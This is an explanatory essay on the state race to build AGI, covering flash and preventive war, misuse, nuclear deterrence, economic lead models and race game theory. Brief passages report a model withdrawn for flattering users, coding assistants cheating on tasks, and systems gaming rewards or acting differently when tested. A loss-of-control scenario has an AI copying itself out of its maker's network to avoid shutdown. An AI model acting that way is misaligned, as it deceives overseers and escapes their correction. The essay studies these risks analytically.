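# Avoiding disaster as a goal in the race between states to build artificial general intelligence

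## What does it mean to aim at avoiding disaster in a race to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most important mental tasks at or above human level, across many fields and with some autonomy. The companies closest to building it are American and Chinese, and many politicians and analysts describe the two countries as racing. A state in this position can aim to reach AGI before its rival. It can also aim to avoid disaster, which means preventing a catastrophe on the world's way to AGI, whichever state is ahead.

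Avoiding disaster and winning the race are often compatible goals. A country gains little from being early if its best AI system then escapes control or ends up with terrorists. But safety takes time, which can let a competitor get ahead. Before an AI company releases a new model, outsiders usually test it for dangerous behaviour, and a competitor can release first while they do. Around 2023, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. By 2025, the outside tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks. These figures come from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to a collection of opposed views on the race, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

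Brundage grants that companies have become better at testing, which would also shorten it. But if that were the only reason, more faults should be fixed before release, and he points to a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, and to coding assistants that cheated on their tasks. This evidence is suggestive at best, since faults are more likely to show up as models improve and more people use them. The companies' own policies are stronger evidence, because in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in them that they might relax their safeguards if others did so.

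### What the words mean

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it may follow AGI quickly, because AI systems can help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion.

Authors mean different things by AGI, and the 2025 collection has no common definition. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, has in mind a system that reasons, learns and plans by itself across several fields, and she assumes that the full version is 15 to 30 years off. Rendall and colleagues define AGI as matching the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Brundage avoids relying on the term, but predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better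 and more cheaply than people. A government would have decades to prepare on Kreps's timeline but about a year on Brundage's.

The word "race" is used even more loosely. In its plainest sense, a race to AGI is a competition in which each state tries to build AGI before the other. Several contributors to the 2025 collection instead describe a race to an AGI-enabled weapon, which they don't define. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count five AI races, including one to dominate the global AI ecosystem and another to manage large-scale AI risk. They add that a country may gain an advantage over its rivals by coping well with AI accidents, in which case some safety work also helps a state compete.

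It is also unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues find no comparable push in China's public statements or conduct. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims that China is racing to build superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. China's government is secretive, so we can't be sure of its intentions from its public behaviour. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing, they may decide that they have to race too.

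A state's lead is the time by which its best AI is ahead of its rival's. Its first-mover advantage is whatever it gains over rivals by reaching AGI before them. This can range from a small benefit to a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let the state dominate all its rivals. Winner-takes-all is the belief that the first state to reach AGI gets nearly all the benefit and the others get nearly none. US president Donald Trump expressed this belief in 2026 when he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders may act on the belief even if it is false.

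### Neither winning nor stopping

In April 2026, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argued in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race, and that such a race seriously endangers the United States itself. They therefore explicitly recommended that Washington prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the path to AGI, "regardless of the course it takes", and keep as many options open as it can for a world with advanced AI. Their plan, AGI Rideout, relies on resilience and on countering rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities.

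Frelinger and Mueller judge a policy by whether it makes catastrophe less likely. They say explicitly that this is a strategy neither for winning the race, which would mean judging a policy by whether it keeps the country in front, nor for restricting the pace of AI, which would mean judging it by whether development slows. A policy can pass their test whether the country is first or second, and whether progress is fast or slow. Protecting AI models against theft, for example, preserves a lead and keeps dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them, without necessarily slowing research much. Cutting a safety test short to release a model a month earlier may help a country stay in front, but it neither slows AI development nor makes catastrophe less likely.

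People who share the goal of avoiding disaster can still disagree about pace. Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to put safety first, but they see racing itself as a large part of the danger. They therefore want the country to avoid provoking a race at all, partly through joint research with China on AI safety.

### The disasters in question

"Disaster" can mean many things. Brundage lists four kinds of crisis and argues that fierce competition makes each more likely.

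He calls the first a flash war, after the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading systems reacted to one another. If two militaries let software detect and respond to threats, one system might misread a movement as an attack and retaliate, the other side's system might retaliate in turn, and the leaders might learn of the war only after it had started. In earlier crises they had at least a little time to communicate and think. Competition adds to the danger because human approval of each step is slow, and a military that requires it may expect to lose to a rival that doesn't. Each side then automates further than it would like. Brundage expects bureaucracy and the preference for human control to delay this but not prevent it. Several nations have given assurances about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt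 that every nuclear power would do so, since the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find the idea attractive.

A state might also deliberately start a war to stop a rival's AI. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but most of what he describes is preventive war, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. A preemptive attack answers a strike thought to be imminent. A state might fear, for example, that its rival will soon have AI that can neutralise the state's nuclear weapons. Because the same AI has civilian and military uses, competing states tend to assume the worst about each other's progress, and they have little time to find out whether they are right. The Cold War powers spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and building contacts between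 their militaries, whereas the situation in AI can change within weeks or months.

Another possible disaster is a catastrophic biological or digital attack by a state or non-state group using AI. Such attacks used to require specialists and expensive laboratories, and a capable AI could replace some of both. The attacker only needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. Companies in a hurry skimp on security, and in 2024 RAND experts found them years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested that model and reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison. It also never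 refused in ten tasks that involved building software exploits, the tools that attackers use to break into computers. Users who run their own copy can get round the safeguards anyway. CAISI did not check whether the biological answers were correct, so its test does not show how useful the model would be to an attacker.

The last crisis is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways that nobody wanted. Brundage thinks it is becoming easy to build AI that knows what people want, but that making it care is still hard. Having more resources and not being switched off are useful for a great many goals, so a capable system with the wrong goal might copy itself out of its maker's network even if it had no hostility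 to humans. Rendall and colleagues cite milder versions in existing systems, some of which knowingly broke rules to get reward, while others recognised that they were being tested and sometimes changed their behaviour.

AGI is quicker to build without regard for safety. A race therefore shortens the time for research on how to control AGI, draws people and money away from it, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together.

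Experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that by hypothesis we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, for example, people could hardly have imagined viruses. This is a good answer to someone who wants to dismiss the risk, but it does not show how large the risk is.

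Kreps disagrees with Brundage at a more basic level. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate, so getting through it quickly could be safer than prolonging it. Her argument depends on rivals being able to see a fair amount of each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the scale of computing in use. She concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by hiding its progress whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to lead to secrecy. If they are right, a fast race would remove the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

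### Three risks or four?

Rendall and colleagues divide the danger differently, into the risks that a racing state will be overtaken by its rival, trigger a war, or lose control of AI altogether. Brundage's two wars fall under the second risk, and loss of control is on both lists. His catastrophic attack has no category of its own, although Rendall and colleagues mention the worry that AI could help someone invent new biological weapons.

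The interesting difference is the risk of being overtaken, which Brundage leaves out. At most one side can win a race, and it may not be the United States, which ought to trouble even a government that cares only about winning. But coming second is a disaster only if the winner can use its position to dominate the loser, whereas a flash war or an engineered pandemic is terrible whoever leads in AI. Whether being overtaken belongs on the list therefore depends on how much power the winner gains. Loss of control complicates this further, because a state might win the race, gain what looks like a decisive advantage and then find that its own AI holds that advantage.

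### The race in late 2026

American companies lead the race. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies behind them. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, roughly matched an American model that was six months older. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The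 gap looks much smaller on other measures. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. Both kinds of figure can be right, because strong models all score near the top on easier tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 percent on one mathematics test against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 41.7 against 78.0 on an unpublished software test. These comparisons also leave out anything companies have built but not released.

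Companies rather than government laboratories built all of these systems, and governments influence them from outside through subsidies, chip controls, security help and regulation or the lack of it. According to Gul, American companies make moonshot attempts at AGI, while China cares more about practical uses and spreading AI through its economy. He considers China's large number of capable developers a national strength, since one or two can fail without removing the country from the frontier. But having many developers may also make disaster harder to avoid. Rendall and colleagues warn that when many developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone, and a government that wants to prevent this has to restrain companies it is also urging to go faster.

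## Would the first state to build AGI win everything?

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is older than the race between the United States and China. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination". He was not thinking mainly of great powers. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he raised the idea while asking what would happen if developers shared their work or kept it secret. The essay describes how American experts who had worried about the misuse of AI in general began to worry mostly about China around 2021 and 2022, and how Washington then restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. The essay attacks those restrictions, so it may oversimplify the history.

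In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a case for an American victory. His essay *Situational Awareness* warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. President Trump put the same idea more briefly in September 2026, when he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He had just blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about the technology. He suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, but didn't say what the winner would win.

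The first state to build AGI would win everything only if its head start gave it more capable AI than its rival had, that AI then made it far richer or militarily stronger than the rival, and the rival could not recover.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to explain how a short lead in AI could give a state a decisive military advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but a US-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He supposes that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a state that was two or three years ahead would have an advantage like the coalition's. If AI improved itself fast enough, he thinks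 a lead of a few months might be enough.

### From an early start to a large lead

How much a lead of several months matters depends on how fast the technology is moving. PolitiFact collected several estimates of the American lead in January 2026. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought that a Chinese company would match the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Chinese models were six months behind. A six-month lead is trivial in shipbuilding, but in AI it could be either trivial or enormous.

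In *Against racing to AGI*, Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Progress may be more continuous than people who want to race seem to imagine, with no level at which a state can suddenly dominate everyone on the level below. A state at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15 but still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. On this view, the first AGI might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but a rival in a close race would have much better AI than that.

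The winner would therefore need a big lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why that is hard to get. More computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. The follower can also catch up through distillation or by stealing the leader's model. AI companies still can't keep out the best state hackers, and a few months of quick fixes probably wouldn't change that. Finally, a state that is about to lose everything has a strong motive to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

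This makes a lasting lead less likely but doesn't rule one out. Companies may use AI to improve their own security, as the two authors concede. A stolen model is also only a snapshot. If the leader improves its AI every few weeks, the thief has to keep stealing or have enough chips and researchers to develop the stolen model at the same speed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also express their doubts in a table of payoffs. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They then lower the 2 to a 1 because the risk of catastrophe makes a mutual race worse, and the 4 to a 3 because the lone racer may not achieve domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning it is no longer the better choice whatever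 the rival does.

| What the rival does | Payoff for racing | Payoff for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | 1 | 0 |

But a government that looked only at this table would still lose nothing by racing. Racing would serve it as well as holding back if its rival held back, and better if its rival raced. The paper cautions against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and its better argument is that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too, whereas a state that holds back can use agreements, and perhaps threats, to keep its rival from racing. The table leaves this effect out. Doubts about winner-takes-all make racing less attractive, but they don't show that it is a mistake without this extra argument.

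### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Even if one state gets far ahead, its rival may still be able to destroy its cities with nuclear weapons, which would make the rival dangerous to conquer. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even this deterrent. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could also build thousands of interceptors for each missile, in case any were still launched. He adds that superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of, such as a way to deactivate every warhead remotely.

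The political scientist James Fearon replies to this kind of claim in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the side with the larger economy and army usually won. North Korea has a tiny economy, 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. Fearon compares the older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A weak state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

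To undo this, he argues, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps have to go right, and nobody can test the plan realistically. The defender can add decoys, which cost much less than what they imitate. It can also physically isolate its launch systems from outside networks (air-gapping) and send orders in codes that exist only on paper. A cyberattack that got through might paralyse the arsenal for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender recovered.

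The defender can also use chance. If a general picks a plan by flipping a coin in private, no AI can know the plan before the order goes out. Missiles that change course at random are hard to intercept for a similar reason. A bomb also doesn't have to travel by missile. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and asks why a desperate state couldn't do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

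He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear arsenal, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among our top five problems if such an AI existed. This is a fair way to limit the argument. If we assume AI can have any power that physics doesn't forbid, then it can beat nuclear weapons and everything else too. It makes little sense to race for a power that we couldn't trust our own government to hold.

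Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment focus on a state's second-strike capability, its ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they list three ways to take it away: destroy the weapons, cut the communications that control them, or block the missiles in flight.

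Submarines are the hardest target. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of sea, and seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help the attacker by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could fill some of the gaps, but they have limited endurance. Many of the sensors would also have to sit in waters that the enemy patrols, and the enemy can jam them or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

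The attacker also needs to find every one of the other side's nuclear weapons. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a search that finds nine out of ten is a failure. Lalwani asks whether the president would believe it if told that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. This is probably the best argument on Fearon's side, because more intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. An AI might produce a superb simulation of the attack, but a leader would still have to risk several cities on a simulation that no one had ever tested against a real attack.

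Fearon's argument relies on the defender noticing the danger and responding to it, and its weak spot is that some responses take years. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that similar periods of vulnerability could recur, and that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. The attacker also needs time. A superintelligence may design a mouse-sized drone in an afternoon, but the attacker would still have to build a billion of them and get them into Russia. A frightened state can disperse its bombers or isolate its networks much faster than that. New discoveries in hacking are more worrying because they would require the least construction.

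### What the winner could still take

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence survives, the winner of the race would not rule the world but would become much better at fighting wars that are not worth a nuclear exchange. Nuclear threats did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about Ukraine to risk their own cities. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its territory, but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon likewise expects early users of AGI to be able to seize some marginal territory, and he worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also leaves open the possibility that one side might find every way its enemy can get into its networks while crippling the enemy's networks, which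 would greatly help its conventional forces, at least for a while.

These prizes are large and unevenly distributed, since most countries have no nuclear weapons. By Fearon's argument, nuclear weapons protect China and the United States from each other. Countries without them, such as Vietnam and Brazil, are protected only if the winner has other reasons for restraint or a nuclear power is willing to fight on their behalf.

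If deterrence fails, Goldstein and Salib expect danger whichever state is ahead. A government that thought its weapons were about to become useless might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" of its own. It might also hide a large stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it, reasoning that this could cause a nuclear winter without missiles. The leading state would have to overcome these dangers before gaining a decisive advantage.

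### Can an economic lead feed itself?

The other route to dominance is through wealth, but history gives little reason to expect it to work. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the host remarks that it is hard to say who won the electricity race. Electricity made some countries rich before others, but the others copied the technology. The question is whether AGI would spread in the same way.

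In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, to find out what the answer depends on. In the model, the gaps between them determine how much richer the leader is. These are gaps in the quality of their technology, in deployment (how much work they have AI do), in hardware such as chips and data centres, and, in some versions, in other capital.

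The gaps affect one another. Better AI is worth deploying more widely, and wide deployment generates experience that improves the AI. Extra income pays for extra hardware, which allows still more deployment. Other forces pull the two economies back together: ideas spread, the follower imitates, and the leader runs out of easy places to use AI. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the model comes down to two equations, in which $x$ is the technology gap and $z$ the deployment gap, both in logarithms:

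$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z \qquad\qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The dots mean rates of change, $\beta$ is how much deployment improves the technology, and $\rho$ is how much better technology increases deployment. Each $\lambda$ is the rate at which one of the gaps grows or shrinks by itself, and is negative if the gap tends to shrink. With $\lambda_x = -0.14$, for example, half of the technology gap would disappear in about five years if nothing else affected it.

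The follower catches up only if $\lambda_x + \lambda_z$ is negative and $\lambda_x \lambda_z$ is greater than $\beta\rho$, which means the forces that close the gaps have to be stronger than the loop between deployment and learning. Sytsma gives an example that is pessimistic for the leader, in which both $\lambda$s are −0.25 and the loop is very weak, with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The lead fades because $\lambda_x \lambda_z$ is 0.0625 and $\beta\rho$ is only 0.005. In another example, both $\lambda$s are −0.2, so technology still spreads quickly, but $\beta$ and $\rho$ are each 0.9. Here $\lambda_x \lambda_z$ is 0.04 and $\beta\rho$ is 0.81, so the lead grows, even though AI does nothing to speed up AI research directly.

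A shortage of hardware helps the follower at first, because it limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But the leader is richer, so it can build more data centres, and the shortage may end up protecting its lead. Slow investment delays the growth of an income gap but doesn't prevent it.

Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to new opportunities either quickly or slowly. For each combination of head start and investment speed, the follower was on course to catch up in 20 to 24 percent of the runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

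| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common, but it hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

Sytsma warns against treating the results as a forecast, so they shouldn't be read as a chance of around fifty percent that somebody gets a hundredfold advantage. The inputs show why. One input is whether a lead in AI technology speeds up its own growth, which in the model means a positive $\lambda_x$. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. When it is positive, the follower never catches up in this model, whatever the other numbers are.

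Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$, meaning that AI progress was self-reinforcing. Those 1,942 are more than three-quarters of all the runs with self-reinforcing progress. Among the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only 82, about one in twenty, reached a hundredfold gap, and more than half were on course for the follower to catch up. Nearly all of the extreme results therefore come from the assumption that AI progress reinforces itself, and the average over all runs mostly reflects how often Sytsma made that assumption.

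Whether progress is self-reinforcing also determines whether the follower can still limit the leader's advantage after falling behind. Sytsma let the follower intervene when the leader was already five times richer. The strongest intervention, representing a package of measures that slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier helped, but strong measures still worked only about a quarter of the time when progress was self-reinforcing.

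Sytsma's model assumes that AGI works reliably, with no accidents or loss of control, and that weaker countries don't form alliances against the leader. It also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, though an appendix shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible if AI replaces human labour only imperfectly. Finally, the model assumes that the forces that help a follower catch up stay constant however far behind it falls. Sytsma notes that if these forces grew with the gap, a lead that widens forever in the model could instead settle at some large but finite size.

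Even a hundredfold economic gap would not amount to world domination. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance, and Fearon's argument suggests that it often wouldn't against a nuclear power. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's today, yet the United States still can't make Russia do a great many things. A country could be a hundred times richer than another and still be unable to take its capital, as is roughly the case with North Korea today.

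### AI that speeds up AI research

The best reply to most of these doubts is that AI, unlike electricity, could cause an intelligence explosion by inventing better AI. The first country whose AI could do the work of AI researchers would make faster progress from then on, and a small lead could become a large one before the other country reached the same point.

The same lead in time can produce a much larger lead in software once AI research is automated. Sytsma uses an estimate by the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that improvements in AI software have recently been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months. In their scenarios, automating AI research makes this three to six times faster, so a doubling takes one or two months. As a rough calculation, suppose the leader is seven months ahead. At the old speed, its software is a little more than twice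 as efficient as its rival's. If the leader automates its research and the rival does the same seven months later, the leader's software will by then be about 11 times as efficient as the rival's with two-month doublings, or 128 times with one-month doublings.

The point about levels in *Against racing to AGI* depends on the speed of progress. When the leader is at level 30, a rival seven months behind may be at level 29 if progress is slow, or at level 15 if it is fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that gains in algorithms could escape the diminishing returns to data and computing power.

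It's less clear how much of the extra speed would turn into a lasting gap. To get the top of the range for $\lambda_x$, Sytsma assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can. With $\lambda_x = 0.5$, a leader whose technology started out 10 percent better would be about three times better after five years, even without help from deployment. With $\lambda_x = -0.14$, its advantage would shrink to 5 percent. The high estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader, which Sytsma makes for simplicity. If rivals could steal or copy nearly everything, the same acceleration would improve their technology too.

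Progress may also slow down by itself. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last, so better AI researchers might only just keep up with harder problems. Philosophers and economists disagree about this, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat it as open. Their own objection applies even if an intelligence explosion is likely. Loss of control is most likely when AI is improving fastest and people have the least time to check it, so the winner may not keep its power in the very scenario where it would gain the most. A government should therefore not assume that it would keep the whole advantage.

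The evidence from 2026 only weakly indicates whether the leader is pulling away. If research gains were compounding for the leader alone, the American lead should have widened as AI took over more of the work. Estimates of the lead did rise a little, from about six months in January to possibly nine in late November, but different people measured different models in different ways, and export controls may explain some of the change. A company that had begun to pull away might also keep its best system for its own research, so outsiders would see the change late.

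### What would settle the question

The first state to build AGI would gain income, better conventional weapons and more leverage over countries without a nuclear deterrent. Expecting these advantages requires only modest assumptions about AI, and the advantages are enough to make governments compete. The claim that the state could also dominate another nuclear power is much stronger, and nobody has shown how a state could be confident of doing so. The most important open question is whether a small lead in AI tends to grow or shrink, because both Sytsma's hundredfold gaps and Aschenbrenner's instant military superiority depend on the answer.

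The most useful measure would be the gap in capability between the leading companies and their followers, including their unreleased models, as AI does more of the research. The leader could stay the same number of months ahead while its lead in capability grew rapidly, as in the seven-month example. If followers kept matching the leader's results on hard tasks even after the leader had automated most of its research, much of the case for winner-takes-all would fail. If they fell further behind with each generation, despite having similar chips and access to published methods, the case would look much stronger. Sytsma would also watch how quickly countries deploy AI, how much of the proceeds they spend on hardware, and how much their models learn from use.

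The military question is harder to settle from outside, because a navy that learned to track every enemy submarine would not announce it. But governments reveal something about their fears by how they spend money. If nuclear powers with good intelligence services suddenly began to disperse their warheads, send more submarines to sea or give more officers launch authority, they would presumably fear that a first strike could destroy their ability to retaliate.

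## Why would a state take risks that could ruin it too?

Even a large danger may not make a sensible government careful, although a state that loses control of its own AI suffers along with everyone else. An invented example shows why. Two states are trying to build AGI, and each can either be careful or rush. The first to build it gets 100 points and the other gets 0. If there is a disaster, neither state gets the 100 points and each loses D points.

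If both states are careful, or both rush, each wins half the time. A state that rushes while its rival is careful wins 90 percent of the time. But rushing also raises the chance of disaster, from 5 percent if both are careful to 15 percent if one rushes and 25 percent if both do.

Suppose D is 100. If both states are careful, they avoid disaster 95 percent of the time, and each then has an even chance of the prize, so each can expect 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5 points. If only one rushes, it can expect 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 100 = 61.5, while its careful rival can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If both rush, each can expect 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5.

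| What the rival does | Payoff for being careful | Payoff for rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 42.5 | 61.5 |
| Rushes | −6.5 | 12.5 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 19 points more by rushing than by not rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 12.5 points each. If neither rushed, each would get 42.5 points and the danger would be a fifth as great.

A bad enough disaster would change their minds. If D were 0, rushing against a careful rival would be worth 76.5 − 47.5 = 29 points more than being careful. Rushing adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster, so each point of D reduces this gain by a tenth of a point. Rushing is therefore the better choice as long as D is below 290. The threshold is the same against a rival that rushes. A government could still rush even if it believed that disaster would be almost three times as bad as victory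 would be good.

The threshold depends heavily on the prize. Suppose the loser ends up under the winner's control, which is worth −100. Two careful states each expect 0 from the prize, because the chances of winning and losing balance out. A lone rusher expects 0.85 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100) = 68 from it, so rushing is the better choice until D exceeds 680. If instead the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, a lone rusher expects 0.85 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40) = 49.3 from the prize, and two careful states each expect 47.5. The difference is only 1.8, so any D above 18 is enough to make both states careful.

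In general, a state does better by rushing until $D$ exceeds $3.4G - M$, where $G$ is the gap between winning and losing and $M$ is the average of the two. States will therefore accept more risk when the prize is more lopsided, and what matters here is how lopsided governments think it is, even if they are wrong.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so lowering safety helps a team little.

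A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks defeat is as bad as disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. Suppose that a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$ if there are $n$ teams, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

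$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams are perfectly safe. Two bitter enemies with $\mu = 1$ choose a safety level of one half, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity would eliminate that risk.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, $\Delta$. Suppose the leader's safety is $s$. The second team can catch up by being $\Delta$ less safe, which would give it a payoff of $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1 - e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of the payoff it loses when a rival wins. It therefore lets the leader win as long as $s$ is no higher than $\Delta/e$. This means a leader can be perfectly safe if it is far enough ahead, but must take more risk to stay in front if its lead is small.

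The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, $\mu = 1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
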